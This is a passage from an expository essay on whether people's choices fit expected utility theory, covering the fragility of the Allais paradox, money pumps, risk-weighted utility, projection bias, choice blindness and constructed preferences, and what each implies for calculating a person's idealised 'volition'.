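The effect depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It appeared in 38 experiments, was absent from 27, and was reversed in the other 16, where more people chose B and C than A and D.

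Three of the studies in their data, by John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016), show how wide the range is.

| Experiment | People | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, Allais's gambles, imaginary millions | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, the same gambles in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
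| Huck and Müller, students, small real prizes | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes, different probabilities | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Allais's probabilities are part of the explanation. To get from A to B, we take an 11% chance away from the middle prize and give 10% to the top prize and only 1% to nothing, so the chances of winning in C and D look almost the same. In the Baillon experiment, 20% went to the top prize and 25% to nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues also found the paradox more often when the middle prize was close to the top one and when the prizes were large and hypothetical. Listing the probabilities directly, rather than describing the gamble in stages or as frequencies, raised the share choosing A and D by about 13 percentage points.

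Even if the paradox is fragile, people may still violate the axiom. Choosing B and C violates independence as much as choosing A and D does, and 59% of the people in the Baillon experiment chose one of these pairs. Conlisk's results also raise a problem for the volition calculation. The two versions offered the same chances of the same prizes, but a calculation based on the choices in one could easily give a different answer from a calculation based on the other.

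The common-ratio effect looks somewhat more robust. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), it appeared in 85 of 143 designs, with no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. The ratio itself had the strongest influence. Reducing it from 0.25, as in the example with $3,000, to Allais's 0.01 made the pattern about 13 percentage points more common.

But random error can produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone has a utility of 0 for nothing, 1 for $3,000 and 1.125 for $4,000. The certain $3,000 then has an expected utility of 1, which is 0.1 more than the 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four shrinks the difference to 0.025. If each comparison includes a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 84% of people choose the certain $3,000, but only 60% choose the 25% chance of $3,000. If the errors are independent,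 34% of people show the common-ratio pattern and 10% show the reverse, although everyone's underlying preferences satisfy the axiom.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, therefore asked for valuations instead of choices. In the example, we would ask what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and what sum, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility implies the same answer to both questions. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

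Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that noise doesn't favour the common-ratio pattern if a person's utility for money fluctuates, because her preferences then satisfy independence at every moment. They also prove that noise can bias average valuations unless people are exactly risk-neutral. Their own test is whether the majority switches. In the example with random errors, 84% and 60% are both majorities for the same side, so the test correctly finds no violation.

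By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid apply the test to McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, which cover a wider range of probabilities and prizes, the figures are 10% and 10%. (The test isn't foolproof for groups. If a small majority slightly prefers the certain payment and the rest strongly prefer the gamble, noise can reverse the majority without anyone violating the axiom.)

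Both sides agree that results depend heavily on the probabilities and prizes chosen, and that earlier experimenters mostly used a narrow range of them. Alternatives to expected utility don't fit results from the wider range well either. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports regularities that no prominent alternative explains.

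### Whether people stand by their choices

Savage at first chose A and D. He then drew up a table like the one with the hundred tickets, changed his mind about C and D, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If other people would do the same, the volition calculation could treat violations of the axiom as mistakes and correct them in much the same way as false beliefs.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates. Participants first saw abstract rules, with coloured circles representing lotteries, and decided whether each rule should choose for them or they would choose for themselves. They then chose between actual lotteries. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the conflict on screen and could change the choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was.

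In the study, 83% of participants accepted independence, and only 14% accepted a deliberately unappealing rule that reversed it. But 75% of those who accepted independence went on to violate it in their lottery choices. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 34% of these cases, dropped the axiom in 16% and left the conflict unresolved in 47%. Participants changed their choices less often for independence than for all six axioms in the study together, where they did so in 47% of cases.

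An online version with 500 participants casts doubt on even the 34%. People changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, but they changed them to fit the reversed rule just as often. This suggests that some of them were deferring to whatever rule they were shown. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average did both about equally often.

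Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, propose using choices that people have reconsidered in this way as a better measure of what they want. This would suit the volition calculation, but it depends on people resolving their conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck's students left almost half of their violations of independence unresolved.

### Money pumps

The main argument that people should satisfy the axiom concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose a woman has the common-ratio preferences and owns a ticket that gives her a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where she will receive $3,000. We offer to replace the $3,000 with an 80% chance of $4,000 if she pays a dollar. The trade turns a 25% chance of $3,000 into a 20% chance of $4,000, so she accepts. If she reaches the second round, she has an 80% chance of $4,000 and will pay another dollar to have $3,000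 for certain instead. She ends up with what her original ticket would have given her, minus two dollars if she reaches the second round and one dollar if she doesn't.

The essay *On expected utility, part 2* describes a similar pump with coin tosses and lives saved. It adds that it is strange to want, before the toss, not to switch if the coin lands heads, and then to want to switch once it has. Bales notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that such arguments exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. The closest equivalent for continuity is a person who would pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but she doesn't lose for certain, because she gets something for her penny.

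If the woman foresees that she will switch back, she can avoid the pump by keeping her dollar and her original ticket. But she would rather have the 20% chance of $4,000, and she would pay to commit herself to it, just as the present-biased woman would pay to lock in a later payment. Alternatively, she can make the first trade and resolve to stick to it, but then she has to turn down a certain $3,000 in the second round, which seems to go against her preferences at that point.

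Mark Machina disputed the money pump argument in 1989. The argument assumes that in the second round a person will choose as if the first round had never happened. But someone who violates independence cares about the whole gamble, including the parts that didn't happen. In Machina's view, she has already borne the 75% risk of getting nothing, and this can affect what she wants now, just as a meal she has already eaten can. She may therefore prefer the 80% chance of $4,000 in the second round, even though she would take the $3,000 if she were offered the same choice without the first round.

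This protects her from the pump, but we can no longer work out what she wants from the options in front of her alone. We also need to know what risks she ran to get there. It is also hard to say how far back to go, since almost everything in a person's life depended on earlier luck.

### Risk as a third ingredient

Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* defends people who make Allais's choices. She argues that besides having beliefs and desires, a person must decide how much weight to give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose the outcomes from worst to best are x₁ to xₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

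u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n, pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better, and r is the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives less weight to improvements that she may not get.

With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, Allais's options score as follows.

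| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |

She prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. Transforming the probabilities with r(p) = p/(2 − p) produces these common-ratio choices, even for someone whose utility equals the number of dollars. Squaring the probabilities doesn't, because 0.8² × 0.25² = 0.2².

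The volition calculation could use Buchak's theory by replacing the person's probabilities in this formula with the true ones. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that someone who gives up independence but keeps the other axioms can still rank her options consistently, so calculating what a person wants doesn't strictly require independence.

But we would have to discover r as well as u. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarter chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Her utility for Bangkok could be 0.75 with r(p) = p, or 0.5625 with r(p) = p². To tell which, we could ask what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is as good to her as an even gamble between Cardiff and Bangkok. She would say 0.875 in the first case and about 0.82 in the second, so her answers would have to be quite precise for us to tell the two apart.

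### The fair coin

Peter Diamond gave a different kind of counterexample in 1967. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equally strong claims to it. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose one of them. The argument that she violates independence is short:

1. She is indifferent between "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney".
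2. By independence, she must remain indifferent if we mix each of these in equal parts with "Ann gets the kidney".
3. The first mixture is simply "Ann gets the kidney", and the second is a coin toss between Ann and Bob.
4. So she must be indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and tossing the coin.

The doctor's preference is harder to dismiss than Allais's choices, because she isn't confused about the probabilities and would probably stand by her preference if someone showed her this argument. Samuelson's defence of the axiom doesn't help either, because what might have happened matters to her. If the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney, this is fair only because Bob would have got it on tails.

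Machina used a similar example, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The daughter wins, and the son argues that his mother ought to toss again because she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright. If she agreed, she would have to keep tossing for ever. But she can reply that he has had his chance. Most people would accept this, so at least in this case it is reasonable to take account of a risk that somebody has already borne.

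### Describing outcomes in more detail

We can also save the axiom by describing the doctor's outcomes more fully. If she tosses the coin, the outcome is "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" or "Bob gets the kidney after a fair draw". If she chooses Ann herself, it is "Ann gets the kidney and Bob never had a chance". If the fair outcomes have a utility of 1 and the unfair one 0.8, tossing the coin has the higher expected utility. The argument from independence no longer applies, because its third step depends on treating two different outcomes as the same.

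The same move works for Allais's choices if we distinguish getting nothing from getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $1 million, which would bring regret. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1, $5 million has 1.2, and getting nothing with regret has −2. The expected utilities are then 1 for A, 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.12 for D. Here the regret is twice as bad as winning $1 million is good. If $5 million had a utility of 1.11 instead, any utility below −0.1 for getting nothing with regret would be enough to make A better than B.

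Stecher (2020) and two co-authors suggest another explanation, that people are averse to receiving nothing. Of the four options, only A rules out receiving nothing. Their experiments supported this explanation and gave little or no support to the idea that people value certainty itself. Giving $0 a very low utility can't explain the choices, since u($0) appears in the same way in both inequalities. To keep the axiom, we would have to count "nothing, when I could have made sure of something" as a separate outcome here too.

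We can even include the date of the choice in the description of an outcome. The woman who prefers the opera on Monday and the pub on Thursday then has a single utility function, because "the opera, as chosen on Monday" and "the opera, as chosen on Thursday" are different outcomes. But this function doesn't help anyone plan her Friday evening, because it only records that she wants the opera when we ask on Monday and the pub when we ask on Thursday.

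John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods* allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. One of his examples is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless "staying at home after turning down the mountains" is a different outcome from "staying at home". Broome's rule allows that distinction only if it is reasonable for Maurice to care about it.

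The rule allows the doctor's distinction, since it is reasonable to care about fairness to Bob. It would probably not allow someone to distinguish between prizes by whether the winning ticket's number was odd or even. Regret is harder to classify. If someone would feel terrible for years after losing a million she could have had for certain, she has a good reason to avoid that outcome, but we could also say that she would have no good reason to feel so bad about a sensible bet.

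Whoever calculates a person's volition would have to decide such questions before knowing whether she has a utility function. The calculation was supposed to correct her beliefs and leave her values alone, but Broome's rule requires a judgement about which of her values are reasonable. We could avoid this by treating any difference she cares about as a difference between outcomes, but then the axioms would rule out very few preferences.

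Describing outcomes in detail also brings back the problem of impossible options, such as lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. Another is getting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" without ever having been offered a million.

### Whether a utility function can fit any behaviour

Whether everyone has a utility function depends on how we describe outcomes. If outcomes include every detail of a person's behaviour, we can always find a function that fits, by giving a utility of 1 to each thing she actually does and 0 to everything else. But if we describe outcomes only by their prizes, some choices, such as Allais's, fit no utility function.

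If a type of function can fit any set of choices, we can't use it to predict what someone will choose. Suppose a person makes 20 choices, each between two options. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of choices, and some function of this kind fits each one. Even after seeing the first 19 choices, we have no basis for predicting the last.

We learn much more from an ordinary utility function over the three holidays. If the traveller satisfies the axioms, seven well-chosen questions about gambles can locate Bangkok's utility to within 1/128. We can then use this number to predict her choices between any gambles over the three cities, unless their expected utilities are very close. If her utility for Bangkok could be different in every gamble, we would need a new question for each, because her earlier answers wouldn't help us predict her choice. Bales treats prediction as a separate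 issue in his argument about AI systems. He says that even if a future system behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, knowing this is useful only if it helps us predict what the system will do.

Adding a single outcome, such as getting nothing and regretting the choice, is a much smaller change. It requires one more number, and we can test the explanation. If regret is the reason someone prefers A to B, she should be more willing to choose B when she will never find out whether she turned down a certain million. If she chooses A just as often, regret probably wasn't the reason.

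The function that fits everything is also useless for the volition calculation. If Fred's utility function assigns 1 to asking for box A and 0 to asking for box B, correcting his beliefs changes nothing, because asking for A has a utility of 1 wherever the diamond is. We can conclude that he wants box B only if we use a utility function that depends on whether he gets the diamond.

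## Perfect knowledge of one's own utility

Fred asks for box A because he is wrong about where the diamond is, but he could also be wrong about how much he would like it. Suppose he wants the diamond because he expects to love wearing it, but he would actually find it gaudy and leave it in a drawer. The volition calculation still gives him box B, because it leaves the diamond's utility at 1, a number based on his false forecast.

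### Four kinds of utility

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists now use it to mean the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that we need both of these concepts and two others.

- Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about this kind.
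- Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when it comes. A person can report it moment by moment.
- Remembered utility is her judgement of the whole episode afterwards.
- Predicted utility is her belief about how an outcome will feel.

In one of their examples, a patient with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

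The volition calculation can help this patient, because he doesn't know that the toaster will shock him. But suppose he reads a warning label and still underestimates how much the shock will hurt. He now gives the right probability to every outcome, so the calculation has nothing to correct.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes because they learn from what they remember. Most of the students who put their hands in cold water chose to repeat the longer trial, which they remembered as less unpleasant. In a later experiment with loud noises, people often chose to hear ten seconds at 78 decibels plus four seconds at 66, rather than the ten seconds alone. This pattern didn't change over the ten decisions they made.

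To measure how good an episode really was, Kahneman and colleagues define its total utility. They assume that adding a neutral period changes nothing, that improving a moment never makes the episode worse, and that replacing one part with a better part always improves the whole. If instant utility is u(t) at time t, these conditions imply that we can rank episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment a value of 0. The third condition is a form of separability. It is more plausible for feelings than for activities, because a walk may feel worse after a morning of tennis, but that is already included in how the walk feels.

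We could try to repair the volition calculation by using total utility in place of decision utility. This would remove errors of prediction and memory, but we would also be assuming that people want only pleasant experiences. Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 8 to running a marathon. She expects to enjoy it, but she will hate it. The corrected utility might be −4 if she is running only for enjoyment, but still 8 if she is running in memory of her brother. She signs up in both cases, so we can't tell from her choice which correction to make.

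Kahneman and colleagues recognize this limit and apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard. Kahneman later had doubts himself, and said in a 2018 interview that people care more about being satisfied with the story of their lives than about their experience.

### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, propose a formula for one common error of prediction. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change, but they underestimate by how much. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where a state might be hunger or addiction. If a person is now in state s′, her prediction of this utility is

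ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′).

If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If α is 1, she expects to have exactly the tastes she has now.

Suppose a hungry shopper is deciding whether to buy a cake to eat tomorrow after a large dinner. Cake gives her a utility of 10 when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and the money it costs is worth 4 to her. With an α of 0.4, she predicts a utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so she buys the cake, although it will give her only 2. If she instead shops when she is full for a cake to eat when she is hungry, she predicts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. She would then refuse to pay a price worth 8 to her, although the cake would give her 10.

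The shopper already knows she will be full tomorrow, so telling her the true probability of being full changes nothing. She also buys the cake under the volition calculation, because it uses her forecast of 5.2 as if it were one of her values.

Projection bias can look like present bias because both lead people to abandon their plans. Someone with projection bias may give tomorrow its full weight but mispredict how much she will enjoy tomorrow's cake. Correcting her forecast would help her, but not someone with present bias who already knows how much she will enjoy the cake and cares less about tomorrow.

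We can get a rough idea of α from an experiment with coffee mugs that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. People who owned a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. Owners predicted that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers predicted that owners would ask $4.39. Applying the formula to these prices gives an α of 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers. But both groups were predicting other people's prices, so this is only indirect evidence about how people predict their own tastes. In another experiment, people predicted the price they would ask if they owned a mug, then asked for significantly more once they had it.

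The formula doesn't cover every error. If people expect to get used to a noise but find it more and more irritating, they mispredict the direction of the change, and no α between 0 and 1 fits that error. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception. In experiments by Kahneman and Jackie Snell in 1992, people also failed to predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption.

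### Snacks and the weather

The experiment in which office workers chose a snack a week ahead, and then mostly switched to an unhealthy one, also tested for projection bias. Read and van Leeuwen (*Predicting Hunger*, 1998) approached 200 workers in Amsterdam either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They promised to bring the snack a week later, at one of these two times. The table shows how many people in each group of 50 chose an unhealthy snack in advance.

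| | Snack will come when hungry | Snack will come right after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Just had lunch when choosing | 56% | 26% |

On average, future hunger raised the share of unhealthy choices by 33 percentage points, so people took their future state into account. But present hunger also raised it by 19 points, although the time of day when someone chooses does not affect how hungry she will be at a fixed time next week. If the hungry people had correctly predicted their tastes just after lunch, 26% should have chosen an unhealthy snack for that time. The actual share was 42%, about a third of the way from 26% to the 78% who chose one for a time when they would be hungry.

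Projection bias doesn't explain why so many people switched when the snack arrived. People who were hungry on both occasions could predict their later tastes from their current ones. Yet the share of this group choosing unhealthy snacks rose from 78% to about 92%, and among people who had just had lunch on both occasions it rose from 26% to about 70%. Read and van Leeuwen attribute these changes to present bias. The volition calculation would have to treat the two biases differently, because only projection bias is an error about one's own tastes.

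The weather has similar effects on larger purchases. Suppose driving a convertible is worth 10 on a warm day and 2 on a cold day, half of all days are warm, and the car costs the equivalent of 7 a day. Its average value is 6, so it isn't worth buying. With an α of 0.5, a buyer on a warm day predicts 10 for warm days and 6 for cold ones, which averages 8, so she buys it. On a cold day she predicts only 4 on average. One warm day is enough for her to make the mistake, and she can't easily undo it. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people with projection bias will therefore tend to buy too many durable goods if they have several opportunities.

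*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 40 million vehicle transactions. When the weather was 20°F warmer than usual for the time of year, convertibles' share of cars sold rose by about 8.5%. A snowstorm of about ten inches raised the share of four-wheel-drive vehicles by about 6% over the next two or three weeks.

These buyers may not have mispredicted their tastes. A sunny day also draws attention to an open roof, and a test drive may teach a buyer something about the car. Buchheim and Kolaska studied a simpler purchase, advance tickets for an outdoor cinema, valid only on a particular date. The weather on the day of purchase does not affect how pleasant the film will be, but it strongly influenced sales. Learning about the product is therefore an unlikely explanation, though sunshine could still draw people's attention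 to outdoor films.

Returned goods are more direct evidence that people regret such purchases. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) examined orders for cold-weather items and found that customers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. A customer who ordered a coat because the cold reminded her that she needed one would have no special reason to return it. But the effect is small for such a large change in temperature, so most customers would presumably have made the same decision in milder weather.

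### Forecasts of feelings

Errors about illness could matter more than errors about coats. In a 1978 study, people without kidney disease predicted that quality of life on dialysis would be 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

Suppose we use these ratings as utilities for someone who must choose between dialysis and an operation that either restores her to perfect health or kills her. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the healthy people's forecast implies that she should have the operation, while the patients' ratings imply that she should refuse it. The volition calculation would correct her belief if she thought the chance was 0.9, but it would still use her own forecast of life on dialysis.

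Patients may use the scale differently from healthy people, so a rating of 0.56 might not mean that they feel better than others expect. But Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which making the scale more precise increased the gap. They also cite one that followed the same kidney transplant candidates for a year. Those who received a kidney had predicted a better life than they later reported, and those who didn't had predicted a worse one. Healthy people's predictions sometimes moved closer to patients' ratings when researchers encouraged them to think about how patients adapt.

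Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that assistant professors expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness more than former assistant professors said it had. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people often judge a long-lasting condition by imagining the moment it begins. For example, becoming paralysed is terrible, so people assume every later day will be too.

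Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the apparent error comes from the questions researchers ask. A researcher might ask a voter how happy she will be if her candidate loses, then ask her after the election how happy she is in general. The voter may take the first question to be about her feelings towards the defeat, while the second covers her whole life. When Levine and colleagues asked about feelings towards the event both times, people predicted the intensity of their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people do overestimate the impact of events, and that misread questions can't explain all the evidence.

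This dispute matters less for the volition calculation than it may seem. Suppose the voter correctly predicts how sad she will be whenever she thinks about the defeat, but doesn't realize that she will soon stop thinking about it. She forecasts her feelings about the event accurately but still overestimates how much it will reduce her total happiness. To correct her estimate, we would need to know how often she will think about the defeat as well as how she will feel when she does.

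### Choice blindness

People can also be wrong about choices they have just made. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph.

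Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. Including those who said later that they had suspected something, the figure was at most 26%. Many participants gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Participants were no better at noticing the switch when the two faces were less alike.

Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. They and their colleagues also found it in shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea, and in people whose answers to moral questions were secretly reversed. In the 2012 study of moral questions, 69% of 160 participants accepted at least one reversed answer.

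People may have had real preferences and just not checked what the experimenter gave them. Nobody expects a psychologist to swap photographs, and little depended on noticing. But the reasons they gave are still a problem for anyone who wants to work out a person's values by interviewing her. Keswani and colleagues recommended asking people for their reasons to tell a change of mind from noise in their answers about kidney patients. If people readily give reasons for choices they never made, their explanations may not show which it was.

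### Coherent arbitrariness

Asking people for prices seems more precise than asking for reasons. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in 2003 with 55 business students. They described six products and asked the students whether they would buy each one for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. They then asked for the highest price each student would pay for each product.

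Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness. People know how similar goods compare, but an irrelevant number can influence how much they think each is worth.

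This is a serious problem for the volition calculation if it is common. The students' answers would let us rank two wines, but we couldn't say how long a student should work to afford a bottle. If the digits from her social security number were 15, we might conclude that two hours was too much, and if they were 85, that five hours was fine. She has no false belief for us to correct, since she knows that the number has nothing to do with wine.

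In a 2006 study, the three researchers found that they could even influence whether people saw an experience as good or bad. They asked some students whether they would pay $10 to hear Ariely read poetry for ten minutes, and others whether they would listen if they were paid $10. The first group then typically offered money for shorter readings, while the second asked to be paid.

Later experiments have found smaller effects. In 2010, Oscar Bergman and colleagues repeated the study of prices and found that the irrelevant number still had an effect, but a smaller one on people who did well on a test of cognitive ability. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found weak or no effects for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated one of Ariely and colleagues' experiments with unpleasant noises and found a much smaller effect. A 2021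 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect overall. Irrelevant numbers can therefore influence what people say they would pay, but the difference between $16 and $56 is unusually large.

### Discovered and constructed preferences

There are two ways to read these findings. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them. In his view, people answer impulsively when a task is new, but consistently once they have had practice, feedback and a reason to take care. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic think that people often have no such preferences, and instead construct an answer when asked, in a way that depends on the question.

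Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known evidence comes from bets like these.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35 in 36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

When offered a safe bet and a long shot, many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 study, 73% of 173 students did this for every pair in which they chose the safe bet. A common explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they set a price.

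The volition calculation can't resolve such a preference reversal. The students know all the probabilities and prizes, so there are no facts to add, and the utility function we get depends on which question we ask. In 1979 David Grether and Plott tried to show that careful experiments with real incentives would remove the effect, but it persisted.

If Plott is right, practice should help more than incentives alone. In 1996 James Cox and Grether found that the usual pattern of reversals largely disappeared after people had repeatedly traded the bets in certain kinds of auction. These people may have been discovering their preferences, but they could also have become consistent by copying market prices. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found some evidence of copying in 2003. People in repeated auctions adjusted their bids towards the previous price, even though it gave them no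 information about how much they themselves would like the good.

To tell the two readings apart, we need to know which answers people settle on as well as whether those answers become consistent. If people discover a preference, two similar groups that start with different questions should reach similar answers after enough practice. If each group instead constructs its preferences from the prices it sees, both groups may become consistent and still disagree with each other.

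The evidence also depends on the kind of good. In 2005, Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave people thorough training and paid practice, and found that owners of mugs no longer asked for more than buyers offered. Andrea Isoni, Loomes and Sugden used similar procedures in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but they still found one for lotteries. The experiment with loud noises also suggests that practice is not enough, because people still chose more noise after ten decisions. They could only learn from what they remembered, and their memories had the same bias each time.

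For pain, though, people do seem to have an underlying preference to discover. Kahneman and colleagues report that when people see the course of two painful episodes side by side, they almost always choose the one with less pain. They choose the worse episode only when they judge each one separately. Once someone points out that duration matters, they agree. We can reasonably conclude that they wanted less pain all along.

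Choice blindness gives more support to Lichtenstein and Slovic. In a 2014 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues again switched some of the photographs, then asked participants to choose between the same faces a second time. Participants became more likely to choose the face they had wrongly believed they chose the first time. If they had only misreported a fixed preference, the false report shouldn't have changed their later choice.

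I would be too confident if I applied my reading of this evidence to all preferences. People probably do have preferences about familiar things, such as coffee or pain, that a careful interviewer could find. But most people choose a career only once or a few times, and can have a first child only once, so they can't practise until their answers settle. It is hard to show that they had a preference about such a choice before anyone asked.

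### Uncertainty about one's own preferences

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied whether people know how unreliable their own answers are. They asked people what guaranteed sum was worth as much to them as a lottery, and then how sure they were that the lottery was really worth that much to them. They use the term "cognitive uncertainty" for a person's doubt about which decision is best for her, which she can have even when she knows every probability and prize.

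According to their theory, people who are unsure move their answers towards some middle value. Suppose a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 to someone and a 90% chance is worth $90. If she moves each answer a fifth of the way towards $50, she will say $18 and $82. Someone who took these answers as her true values would conclude that she likes small chances of winning and dislikes small chances of losing, although her utility is just the number of dollars.

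Enke and Graeber found that people who reported more uncertainty gave answers closer to the middle. Making the lotteries more complicated made people less certain and moved their answers even closer to the middle. Some choices that seem to violate expected utility may therefore be rough answers from people who would satisfy it if they could work out what they wanted.

This fits Plott's view, since the theory assumes that the lottery has an exact value to the person and that she is unsure what it is. But someone with no exact value in mind would also say she was unsure. More complicated lotteries would make an answer harder to construct as well as harder to discover.

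Even so, interviewers benefit from knowing how sure people are of their utilities. For the patient described earlier, the operation has a true success rate of 0.9, a cure has a utility of 1, and death has a utility of 0. If she can say only that her present condition has a utility between 0.5 and 0.8, her volition is still to have the operation, because every number in that range is below 0.9. If the range is 0.85 to 0.95, we can't calculate whether she would want it. More facts about the operation won't help unless they change the success rate, and asking her again won't help if she has no more precise preference to discover.

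## Separating values from beliefs, and the several sources of motivation in one person

If people can't report their utilities reliably, we could try to infer them from their choices. The volition calculation keeps a person's utilities but replaces their probabilities, so we would have to separate the two, and a choice depends on both. In 2003 the computer engineer Wei Dai objected to Yudkowsky that nobody can separate them by looking at a person's choices.

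### Two women who always choose alike

Suppose Clara and Dora can each bet on whether it will rain tomorrow, and the prize is a ticket to an open-air swimming pool. Clara thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the ticket has a utility of 1 for her in either case. Dora gives rain a probability of 0.8, but the ticket has a utility of only 0.625 for her if it rains and 2.5 if it is dry. Losing a bet has a utility of 0 for both of them.

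| | Clara, bet on rain | Clara, bet on dry | Dora, bet on rain | Dora, bet on dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After both hear the same forecast | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.588 | 0.147 |
| Once both know it will rain | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| With true frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4375 | 0.75 |

At first both women are indifferent between the bets. They would also agree about every other option if Dora's utilities were Clara's multiplied by 0.625 for rain and by 2.5 for dry weather. Each possible result would then add the same amount to both women's expected utilities, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5.

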